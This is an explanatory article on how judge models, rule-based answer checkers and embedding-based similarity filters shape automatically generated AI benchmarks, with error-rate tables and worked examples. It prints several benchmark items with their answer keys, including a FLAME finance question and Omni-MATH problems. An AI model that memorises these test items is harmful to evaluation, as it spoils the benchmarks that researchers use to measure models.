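# Judge models and semantic-similarity filters in synthetic benchmark generation: how automated grading and deduplication can distort the data they produce

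## What do the judge and the similarity filter do when a benchmark is generated automatically?

A benchmark is a set of questions with reference answers that researchers and companies use to score and compare AI models. Experts used to write the questions or adapt them from exams and textbooks, but language models now write many of them. One model, the generator, writes the questions and usually the reference answers, called the answer key. Other components then decide which questions stay. A judge model is a language model that decides whether an answer matches the answer key, and a similarity filter deletes questions that look like repeats of others in the set. Both make mistakes, and those mistakes affect which questions end up in the benchmark.

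New benchmarks are generated automatically mainly because the older ones are becoming less useful for comparing the top models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and found 29 of them highly or very highly saturated, meaning that the top models score so close together, and so near the best score yet achieved, that the benchmark cannot reliably rank them. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index of 1 means there is no gap. "High" saturation starts at 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors or less.

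The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the noise is estimated. Akhtar and colleagues replaced each benchmark's size by its square root, so that 10,000 questions count as 100. When they used the full size instead, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same band, though the order of the benchmarks barely changed. The study's saturation rates were 54.5% for benchmarks over five years old and 42.9% for those under two, a difference that is not statistically significant, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. Some individual benchmarks are clearly saturated. *BenchEvolver* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the best models solve more than 99% of the newest easy problems at the first attempt.

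Public questions also leak into the text that models train on, a problem known as contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, in which GPT-4 reproduced a hidden answer option word for word 57% of the time. When a benchmark leaks, a pipeline can write a new set of questions cheaply. Islam and colleagues paid about $515 in model fees for 1,854 questions, or 28 cents each, while their experts needed about 24 minutes per question just to check a sample.

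Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks tended to be more resistant to saturation, which is a concern for anyone who hopes to automate the creation of replacements. However, the groups they compared also differed in age, so the comparison is only weak evidence that curation made the difference.

### From a textbook chapter to a question with a key

Islam and colleagues built a pipeline called FLAME at the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. It is a good running example because they published its prompts and most of its counts. First, a domain expert picks textbooks (three on machine learning, one on corporate finance and one on personal finance), and software splits them into a total of 84 chapters. The software also removes the end-of-chapter exercises so that the generator cannot copy them.

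Gemini 3.1 Pro, the "designer" (FLAME's name for the generator), then takes turns with Claude Opus 4.6, the "verifier". Islam and colleagues chose models from different companies to lower the chance that both make the same mistake. *AutoSciBench* (2026), which generates tasks for scientific agents, instead uses one model for every stage of a given build, either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The designer first writes a structured summary of the chapter's concepts, rules and procedures and how they depend on one another. It then writes a solution before writing the question. The solution is a trace, a graph in which each node is an intermediate result and each edge is an operation that leads from one result to the next. Islam and colleagues had found that a model asked directly for a question often produced one only superficially related to the chapter.

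One question from the Personal Finance set comes from a chapter on diversification. An investor spreads $100,000 evenly over N independent roulette tables, each with a 55% chance of doubling the stake, and has a 2.28% chance of ending up with less than $100,000. Alternatively, the investor splits the money evenly between asset A, which has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 8%, and asset B, which has an expected return of 14% and a standard deviation of 12%. The chance of a loss is again 2.28%. What is N, and what is the correlation between the two assets?

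The trace starts from the 2.28% tail, which begins two standard deviations below the mean. The expected payoff at the tables is $110,000, so one standard deviation must be $5,000. That standard deviation also equals 100,000 × √0.99 / √N, which gives N = 400 × 0.99 = 396. For the two assets, the expected return is 10%, so the standard deviation must be 5%, and the variance equation 0.0025 = 0.0016 + 0.0036 + 0.0048ρ gives a correlation ρ of −0.5625. The correct answer is option A, which combines N = 396 with ρ = −0.5625. Option B has the same correlation but N = 400, which a solver would get by dropping the factor of 0.99.

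The designer then checks the question for undefined notation and missing information and repairs it. Next, the verifier checks the trace step by step and confirms that exactly one option matches its result. The verifier is prompted not to solve the problem from scratch. Islam and colleagues argue that checking a written solution is easier and more reliable than finding one. This is plausible, but a verifier that follows the trace can easily miss a reading of the question that the trace does not cover. The designer then trims the wording and removes phrases such as "according to the chapter". The verifier's last check is largely about form, for instance whether there are five options, whether the wrong ones are plausible and whether the question demands the intended kind of reasoning. If a question fails, the designer receives the verifier's diagnosis and gets up to three more attempts before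 the pipeline discards the question.

### Solvers, and the filters that depend on them

FLAME has no solver stage, in which a model attempts each generated question without seeing the answer key. Many other pipelines have one and use it to apply two filters. An agreement filter keeps a question only if the solvers' answers match the key. A difficulty filter keeps a question only if solvers fail it often enough. These filters conflict, so a pipeline that wants both usually needs two kinds of solver.

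*ToolGate* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects questions by giving software to one solver and withholding it from another. The questions are about FEniCSx, a program that numerically solves the differential equations of physics and engineering. In item 0023, the solver must deform a 17 × 14 mesh, solve an equation on it and choose the value of an integral, given to six decimal places, from four options. The generator's script, rerun on its own, returned B, the proposed key. GPT-5.4, without the software, answered C in all three attempts, so the item counted as hard. GPT-5.5, which had the software but not the key or the script, answered B, and the pipeline accepted the item.

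Those three Cs turned out to be weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues later found that GPT-5.4 had picked C in 66% of all its calls, whatever the question. They shuffled the options and repeated the screen on all 478 candidates whose scripts had reproduced the key. Of the 260 that the first screen had rejected as too easy, 191 no longer counted as easy. After further screens by stronger models, 128 of the original 500 candidates remained. No judge model was involved, since a program can match a chosen option to the key. But the solver stage still sorted questions by something other than difficulty.

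*Backtrader-Bench* (2026), on algorithmic trading, also uses one solver with tools and one without, and it sets aside the questions that the solver with tools gets wrong for a person to review. Wu and colleagues instead compare each new programming problem with the old one it was derived from, and keep the new one only if a panel of models fails it more often. In one case, a model solved the old problem in all eight attempts and the new one in four.

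When answers are free text, a program cannot simply match options, because the same correlation can be written as "−9/16" or "minus 0.5625". A judge model therefore reads the question, the answer key and the solver's answer and returns a verdict, which the filter acts on.

Some pipelines use a judge at this stage without a solver. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to score each generated instruction from 1 to 10 on criteria such as relevance and correctness. The pipeline returns any instruction that scores below 8 to the generator with feedback, and drops it after a fixed number of failures. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the items and keys for *AgentAtlas* (2026), a set of 1,342 items about the behaviour of AI agents. It then served as one of two judges that voted to keep, revise or discard the items, partly by looking for inconsistent keys. FLAME's verifier is also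 this kind of judge, and its final prompt calls it an "LLM-as-a-judge". These models rate the question itself and have no solver's answer to compare with a key, so their errors are harder to define and count.

### The similarity check

A generator that uses the same chapter repeatedly tends to repeat itself, so FLAME guards against repetition at two stages. During generation, the prompt lists every question already accepted from the chapter and forbids near-duplicates, including any question that a solver could answer by the same mental steps as an earlier one, even if the story and numbers differ. After the chapter is finished, a similarity filter checks the accepted questions for repeats.

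The filter works on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. For each question FLAME joins the question text to the text of the correct answer (for the roulette question, the correlation of −0.5625 and N = 396) and passes the result to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. It then compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

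cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let three questions have the embeddings a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (24, 7), with lengths 5, 5 and 25. Then

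- cos(a, b) = (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96
- cos(b, c) = (96 + 21) / 125 = 0.936
- cos(a, c) = (72 + 28) / 125 = 0.80

The similarity threshold is the value above which two items count as duplicates. FLAME sets it at 0.90, goes through the questions in order, and discards any whose similarity to a question already kept exceeds that value. In the example, the order a, b, c keeps a, drops b because of a, and keeps c. The order b, a, c keeps b and drops the other two. So the filter can keep two of the same three questions or only one, depending on which the generator wrote first. Sordo and colleagues apply the same principle with a different embedding model, but they measure distance instead of similarity, so a small value marks a duplicate.

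FLAME's published counts show how much work each stage did.

| Domain | Generated | Passed at first check | Passed after repair | Discarded by verifier | Removed as duplicates | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Finance | 220 | 208 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 199 |
| Corporate Finance | 800 | 772 | 18 | 1 | 104 | 685 |
| Machine Learning | 1,060 | 910 | 93 | 7 | 33 | 970 |
| Total | 2,080 | 1,890 | 116 | 8 | 151 | 1,854 |

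The columns don't quite add up, but the proportions are still clear. In Personal Finance, 7 of the 220 candidates neither passed nor failed. Across all three domains the number is 66, and the Corporate Finance total is off by one. In this pipeline, the verifier rejected 8 questions, while the far simpler similarity filter removed 151. At the same threshold, the share of accepted questions the filter removed varied from about 3% in Machine Learning to 13% in Corporate Finance.

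FLAME runs the filter one chapter at a time, so it never compares questions from different chapters or books. Two of the machine learning textbooks cover transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and Islam and colleagues print a sample question from each. Both questions require the solver to compute self-attention, the central operation of a transformer, on a small matrix and then add the original input back in. One question involves a mask and the other a normalisation step, so it is debatable whether they are duplicates, but no step of the pipeline checks for duplicates across books.

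The roulette question is among the final 199, filed under "Portfolio Diversification and Construction" and labelled hard. The label is the difficulty level requested in the prompt, and no one measured the question's difficulty during construction. When Islam and colleagues later tested 12 models on the finished benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question under that heading correctly.

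### Gatekeeper and grader

The judge decides which questions to keep while the benchmark is being built, and it also grades the answers of models tested on the finished benchmark. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for robots and simulated agents, notes that a model can be used in generation, adjudication or both, and asks that every benchmark state which. Sordo and colleagues use a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for grading, while in *A2RBench* (2026), a generated set of abstract reasoning puzzles, the judge role covers both reviewing new puzzles and marking solvers' final answers.

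FLAME uses multiple-choice questions so that grading needs no judge. Its evaluation cost breakdown still lists one, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview, which received the question, the answer key and each model's response, presumably to extract the chosen option from a long answer.

If a judge wrongly rejects a correct answer during grading, one model loses a point but the benchmark stays the same. If it makes the same mistake as part of an agreement filter, the question may be removed from the benchmark, and later users cannot tell that it ever existed. Grading errors are also easier to fix, because anyone who has the stored answers can run a better judge over them. A deleted question is lost unless the builders keep a record of what they rejected, as Zhang and colleagues do.

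A judge can make two kinds of error. It can mark a wrong answer as right, which is a false acceptance, or mark a right answer as wrong, which is a false rejection. A judge that often makes the first error is lenient, and one that often makes the second is strict. The table below gives invented figures for 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
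| Judge accepts | 570 (true acceptances) | 40 (false acceptances) |
| Judge rejects | 30 (false rejections) | 360 (true rejections) |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 40 / 400 = 10%. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, 30 / 600 = 5%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, 570 / 610 or about 93%, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, 570 / 600 = 95%. "Right" means actually correct. The answer key may be wrong, so a judge that matches answers to it perfectly can still make both kinds of error.

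Precision depends on the proportion of answers that are right as well as on the judge. If both error rates stay the same but the questions are so hard that only 100 of the 1,000 answers are right, the judge accepts 95 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and precision falls to 51%. The score also becomes less accurate. On the easier questions, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled, giving a score of 61% when the true figure was 60%, but on the hard ones the score is 18.5% when the true figure is 10%.

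The same measures apply to the similarity filter. A false removal deletes an item that was not a duplicate, and a missed duplicate is a pair of items that test the same thing and both stay in. Precision is the share of removed items that were duplicates, and recall is the share of surplus copies that the filter removed. There is some evidence on recall for FLAME, because an inspection of every question from a random tenth of the chapters found no near-duplicates within a chapter. Islam and colleagues report no such inspection of the 151 questions that the filter deleted, so its precision is unknown.

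## How often does a judge misgrade an answer when it has the answer key?

Researchers have measured judges' errors much more often than similarity filters' errors, and judges' error rates vary widely. A GPT-5 judge that compares whole numbers with the key almost never errs, while some other judges accept more than a quarter of the wrong answers to university-level science questions.

Much of the evidence comes from research on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many problems and gets a reward for each answer a checker accepts. The checker does the same job as the judge in a benchmark pipeline. Most of these studies count an answer as right if it is equivalent to the key, so they don't measure errors caused by a faulty key.

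### Rule-based checkers

A rule-based checker can grade answers in place of a judge model and needs less computation. It extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected two model-written answers to each problem, and had GPT-4o label all 8,000 answers as matching the key or not. Human labels for 1,000 of the answers agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

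On answers from one of the stronger solvers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, all three checkers had a precision above 99%, so an answer that passes the rules is almost certainly right. Recall was much lower, at 86% on average, so the checkers rejected about one right answer in seven. On Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset, recall fell to 78%, and on a set of general science questions one checker's recall was only 47%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, puts average recall in mathematics at 86% to 93%.

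The false rejections happen because a correct answer can be written in many ways. Rules often fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. The rules' recall also fell as the solvers improved. Huang and colleagues think this is because problems that only strong models can solve tend to have complicated answers, which the rules fail to match. If so, a benchmark graded by rules will underrate the best models more than weaker ones.

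In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and collected the roughly 226,000 answers that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models reviewed these answers, and both marked 87,000 (38.5%) as correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of those by hand and found one mistake. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting (such as a missing space) and then notation (such as an interval where the key has an inequality).

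The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right, not the false rejection rate. Xu and colleagues started with about a million answers. If nearly all the answers the checker didn't reject were right, it rejected 87,000 of about 860,000 right answers, a false rejection rate of roughly 10%. This is in line with the figures from Huang and colleagues.

The error rate of rule-based checkers depends heavily on how they are configured. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. These checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but the audit found that one configuration accepts any answer that is off by one when the key is 10,000 or more, so it would accept $110,001 when the key is $110,000.

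The usual checker for code is a set of tests that the program must pass. These tests tend to err in the other direction, because a wrong program can pass when there are too few tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which using 80 times as many tests for the programming benchmark HumanEval lowered models' pass rates by up to 29%.

Pipelines can also have a language model write the checking program. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 565 tasks in scientific data analysis. To test the method, the paper compared model-written scripts with scripts that doctoral students had written by hand for 50 other tasks. Across 424 solutions, the two kinds of script agreed 87.5% of the time. Scripts from a cruder method rejected every solution and still agreed with the students' scripts 86.1% of the time. This implies that only about 59 of the 424 solutions were right.

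The better scripts accepted 66.1% of those right solutions, or about 39, and 9% of the 365 wrong ones, or about 33, so nearly half of the solutions they accepted were wrong by the students' standard. Moussa and colleagues describe the accepted solutions as reliable, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

### Judge models

A judge model can recognise many of the equivalent answers that rules reject, but it usually accepts more wrong answers too. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A language model did worse on both counts, rejecting 16.2% of the right answers and accepting 33.6% of the wrong ones.

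Small judges are not always lenient, though. Huang and colleagues gave several of them only the answers that a rule-based checker had failed to accept. A judge that guessed at random had a precision of 17%, so about one in six of these answers was right. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, accepted only 51% of the right answers, with a precision of 84%. These figures imply that it accepted about 2% of the wrong ones. General-verifier, a model trained specifically to compare answers with keys, accepted a similar share of the wrong answers but 86% of the right ones.

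Using the rules first and a small judge second raised overall recall by about three points over the rules alone, and precision stayed above 98%. The gain is modest, but it takes little extra compute because the judge grades only the answers the rules reject.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, tested judges on a wider range of subjects. They collected 3,989 university- and competition-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and had one model, QwQ-32B, answer them all. Two people labelled each answer and a third reviewed the labels. About 45% of the answers were right. Li and colleagues give each judge's accuracy and recall, from which the false acceptance rate f follows:

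accuracy = s × recall + (1 − s) × (1 − f)

Here s is the share of answers that are right. Qwen3-14B, for instance, had an accuracy of 91.1% and a recall of 93.7%, so 0.911 = 0.45 × 0.937 + 0.55 × (1 − f), which gives f = 0.11. The same calculation gives the following estimates for other judges, all of which saw the full response and could reason before giving a verdict.

| Judge | Type | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
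|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I | trained as a judge | 6% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | trained as a judge | 22% | 14% |
| general-verifier | trained as a judge | 32% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | general-purpose | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | general-purpose | 20% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | general-purpose | 28% | 7% |

These figures are rough. The percentages for individual subjects are more consistent with about 52% of the answers being right than with 45%, which would shift the false acceptance rates by up to four points. The published tables also appear to swap the recall figures of two other xVerify models, so small differences between judges deserve little weight.

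Li and colleagues conclude that specialised judges tend to be strict and general-purpose models lenient. This is true of xVerify, but general-verifier, also a specialised judge, was the most lenient in their table. In the test by Huang and colleagues, however, general-verifier accepted only about 2% of the wrong answers. The two tests used different prompts and subjects, and the responses Li and colleagues used averaged more than 4,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A developer who picked general-verifier for its results on short mathematics answers could find it unexpectedly lenient on chemistry.

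*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judge models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eight sets of mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts, and a program checked them by comparing the solver's answer with the key. The best judge, Phi-4, was correct 89.6% of the time when it had to answer within ten tokens.

False acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the top three judges' errors. About 10% of their verdicts were wrong, so about 6% or 7% of all verdicts were false acceptances and about 4% were false rejections. The separate error rates for right and wrong answers depend on the overall share of right answers, which Laddha and colleagues do not give. If three quarters of the answers were right, a typical top judge would have accepted about 26% of the wrong answers and rejected about 5% of the right ones.

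Some of these errors may be the program's rather than the judges'. The top three judges scored about 88% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and between 79% and 80% on HellaSwag, where the solver picks the best ending for a passage. These judges come from two companies, yet a majority vote by the best three-judge panel raised overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

Laddha and colleagues attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the common sense the task requires. But a judge with the key only has to compare one option with another, so it seems at least as likely that the program misread the same responses every time. If the program marks a right answer wrong, a judge's correct acceptance of it is counted as a false acceptance.

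Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, checked a GPT-5 judge against a program that grades whole-number answers. Their benchmark uses mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, and 227 of its 339 main questions have a whole-number key. The program found a final answer in 70,431 of 95,072 responses and agreed with the judge on 99.31% of those. The judge accepted 351 answers that the program rejected (0.50%) and rejected 132 that the program accepted (0.19%).

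Of these 483 disagreements, 463 occurred when the program had to guess which number in the response was the final answer. Park and colleagues found that it often picked an intermediate result instead. The judge and the program disagreed on only 20 (0.04%) of the 44,982 responses that marked the answer clearly or contained nothing else.

This is strong evidence that a capable judge can compare whole numbers almost perfectly. It is much weaker evidence about the cases where a pipeline needs a judge: the other 112 questions, whose keys are mostly fractions and expressions, and the quarter of responses in which the program found no answer.

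Grading gets harder when the judge has to do more than compare final answers. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) first asked one general-purpose model to check the final answers to Olympiad-level problems and look for four kinds of flaw in the reasoning. Its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions.

Sheng and colleagues then split the task among five judges. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, only compared the final answer with the key, and it made no mistakes on the labelled solutions. The judges for logical gaps and improper rounding were each 96% accurate, and the judge for conclusions based on a few numerical examples was 91% accurate. The arithmetic judge was only 71% accurate, even though it turned the calculations into Python code and ran them. A solution had to satisfy all five judges to pass, so errors by the arithmetic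 judge alone could change many of the final grades.

### Why some judges are lenient and others strict

The form of the answer explains part of the difference. In the test by Li and colleagues, xVerify-8B-I accepted 96.5% of the right answers in chemistry but only 55.8% in mathematics, probably because two equivalent formulas can look very different. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-14B, which accepted 95.9% in chemistry and 80.1% in mathematics. A strict judge may therefore do much more harm to an algebra benchmark than to a benchmark of chemical names.

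Larger judges are usually more accurate, but only up to a point. Among the Qwen3 models that Laddha and colleagues tested with ten-token verdicts, accuracy rose from 68% at 0.6 billion parameters to 84% at 1.7 billion, 88% at 4 billion and just under 90% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B made more errors of both kinds than Qwen3-14B. Size probably helps more on problems that a small judge could not solve itself.

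A prompt can make a weak judge too lenient or too strict. When Laddha and colleagues told the judge to give partial credit and forgive minor errors, the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, because the model began to accept wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. A prompt that demanded strictness cut the accuracy of Phi-4-mini from 87.6% to 75.7% when it could reason at length, because it rejected right answers. With ten-token verdicts, neither prompt changed the accuracy of Qwen3-14B or Phi-4 by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

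Letting a judge reason before it answers often helped on general reasoning questions, but it could hurt on mathematics. Qwen3-4B improved from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, while Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems. Laddha and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-3B reasoned first, its mathematics errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge had followed the solver's argument instead of checking the final answer against the key. A short verdict can therefore be more reliable for grading against a key, and can take less compute.

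How lenient a judge appears also depends on where the wrong answers in the test came from. A solver's wrong answer usually follows from a plausible argument. Researchers sometimes produce wrong answers in bulk by corrupting right ones, and these may be easier to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of this kind in which AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. The 2% figure is weak evidence of how often the model would accept a solver's own mistakes.

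The choice of right answers can also distort the results. Huang and colleagues gave their small judges only answers that the rules had failed to accept, so most of the right answers were in an unusual form. The judges would have rejected a smaller share of the right answers in a normal mixture.

Some judges also accept answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. The measurements here mostly support that view, so benchmark builders should probably test the judge on answers from the solvers and subjects they plan to use.

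### What a small validation sample can show

Many pipelines report only a brief check of their judge. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generated tens of thousands of imaginary software tools for training AI agents and used a language model to simulate their responses. A judge had no answer key, so it looked for incorrect responses using each tool's description. In one case, it flagged a simulated tool that had accepted a start date later than the end date.

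Castellani and colleagues report that the judge was 97% accurate at identifying incorrect behaviour and that they prioritised a low false positive rate. The accuracy figure does not separate false positives from false negatives. When they inspected 200 simulated responses by hand, 94% were correct, so a judge that approved every response in that sample would have been 94% accurate.

Even separate error rates can mislead when the sample is small. Besides its checking scripts, D3-Gym used a GPT-5.2 judge, also without an answer key, to decide whether each reference solution's output was complete and plausible. One of the researchers labelled 52 outputs, and the judge agreed on 48. All four disagreements were false rejections, and Moussa and colleagues concluded that the judge was conservative and did not let poor outputs into the dataset.

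The judge's recall was 0.87, which together with the four false rejections implies that about 31 of the outputs were good and 21 were bad. The claim that it lets nothing bad through therefore rests on 21 cases. If the judge accepts a share p of all bad outputs, the chance that it will reject 21 in a row is (1 − p)²¹. This chance equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13

So a judge that accepts 13% of bad outputs would still get a perfect result in one such test out of 20, which makes 13% the usual 95% upper bound. The false rejection rate is just as uncertain. It was 4 out of 31, or 13%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 30%.

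The uncertainty is substantial across the whole dataset. The judge reviewed the outputs of 1,263 tasks and accepted 565. If it accepted 13% of the bad outputs and rejected 13% of the good ones, about 540 outputs would have been good, and around 95 of the 565 accepted tasks, or one in six, would have a bad reference output. Nothing in the sample suggests that the true number is that high, but the sample cannot rule it out. The sample also relies on one person's labels.

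The final-answer judge's perfect score in the study by Sheng and colleagues has the same weakness. If half of the 80 labelled solutions had wrong final answers, the judge's true false acceptance rate could still be as high as 7%.

When a judge accepts none of the wrong answers in a sample, the upper bound on its false-acceptance rate is roughly three divided by the number of wrong answers. With 50 wrong answers the bound is about 6%, and with 100 it is about 3%. To show that a judge accepts fewer than 1% of wrong answers, a developer needs to test it on about 300 of them and find no false acceptances.

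## What happens when the problems are too hard for the judge, or the answer key is wrong?

A judge with a low average error rate can still make many errors on the hardest problems, which matter most when a benchmark compares the best models. Faulty answer keys cause further errors, even with a good judge.

### Two judges, one set of Olympiad answers

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Its judge, Omni-Judge, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to compare a solver's answer with the key. The original paper, *Omni-MATH* (2024), validated Omni-Judge against GPT-4o, and the two judges ranked the tested models in the same order. Solvers have improved greatly since then. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) checked whether the problems and the judge were still good enough.

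A PhD-level mathematician reviewed all the problems twice, edited 647 of them (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for a judge that compares final answers. Of the tagged problems, 115 asked for a proof, 61 came with an image in the original contest, 54 asked for an estimate and 25 had other defects, such as containing their own solution. Some had more than one tag. That left 4,181 clean problems. The audit covered the problem statements but did not systematically check the answer keys.

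Five leading models of the time answered the clean problems, and Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini each graded every answer against the answer key. The last four columns below show the score given by Omni-Judge minus the score given by GPT-5 mini, in percentage points, for each difficulty quartile.

| Solver | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Gap, easiest quarter | Gap, second quarter | Gap, third quarter | Gap, hardest quarter |
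|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −1.5 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −3.3 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −3.1 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −2.5 | −3.9 | −5.7 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third when Omni-Judge graded the answers and first when GPT-5 mini did. On the hardest quarter of problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and Kimi 3.9 points higher, so the choice of judge changed the gap between the two solvers by about 16 points. An error that affected all solvers equally would not have changed the ranking.

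These gaps understate how often the judges disagreed, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. On GPT-5's answers, the overall gap is 1.1 points, or about 44 answers, but the judges gave different verdicts on 338. This means Omni-Judge rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 disagreements to see which judge was wrong. Ballon and colleagues report that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of cases, but this figure excludes 14 cases that involved a fault in the dataset, and the published counts imply that it represents 81 of 84 cases. It also covers only disputed verdicts, which were about 8% of all verdicts on GPT-5's answers. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misgraded roughly 7% of GPT-5's answers, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake, which a review of disagreements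 can't find.

An error rate of 7% matters here because GPT-5 mini's scores for the top three solvers differ by only 5.4 points. The review covered only GPT-5's answers, so the evidence that Gemini deserved first place is indirect. I would still be surprised if Omni-Judge's ranking were better.

Most of Omni-Judge's errors came from incorrectly determining whether two answers were equivalent, and some were elementary. For example, the answer key for a problem about a conical flask was 1/2 + √93/6, and Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer of (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number.

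Other comparisons were much harder. One problem asks for the minimum, over all orderings a₁, …, aₙ of the numbers 1 to n, of the sum of min(aᵢ, 2i − 1). The key leaves the answer as a sum:

Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), for i from 1 to n

GPT-5 gave the closed form ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For n = 4, the terms of the sum are 1, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 7, and the closed form gives ⌈20/3⌉ = 7. To show that the two always agree, a judge has to find where the smaller term changes. The term 2i − 1 is the smaller one (or equal) as long as 3i ≤ n + 2, so it applies to the first m terms, where m is (n + 2)/3 rounded down. Those terms are the first m odd numbers, which add up to m². The remaining terms run from n − m down to 1, so the total is

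m² + (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2

If n = 3k, then m = k and the total is k² + k(2k + 1) = 3k² + k, which equals n(n + 1)/3. The cases n = 3k + 1 and n = 3k + 2 work the same way, except that n = 3k + 1 requires rounding. Omni-Judge rejected the answer because it contained a ceiling function and the key did not. GPT-5 mini split the sum at the right place and accepted the answer. Even with a correct key, the judge needed to do a short proof to grade this answer.

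### When the key is wrong or incomplete

Eleven of the 100 reviewed disagreements involved a wrong or incomplete key, and three involved an ambiguous problem. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. The stored solution covers only a pair with the smallest possible sum, so it misses the larger pairs that follow from it. Infinitely many pairs work, and GPT-5 correctly described them all as the solutions of m² + n² = 5(mn − 1).

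GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to treat the key as correct, marked the answer wrong because it contained extra pairs. Omni-Judge, the weaker judge, correctly accepted the answer, but only because it made a mistake. It found the key's four pairs among GPT-5's solutions and treated the two answers as equivalent.

A key can also be wrong because the question has no answer. For 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 replied that information was missing, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed by hand that it was. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. One of these problems asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" when x = 3, but includes no figure. The key is 23, so the accurate reply scored nothing, though a lucky guess would have scored a point.

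The estimation problems had a similar fault. One asked how many numbers up to a million have a certain property, and the contest awarded points by closeness to the true count of 130,348. GPT-5's estimate of 143,498 would have earned 18.44 points, most of the points available, but Omni-Judge compared it with the exact count and marked it wrong.

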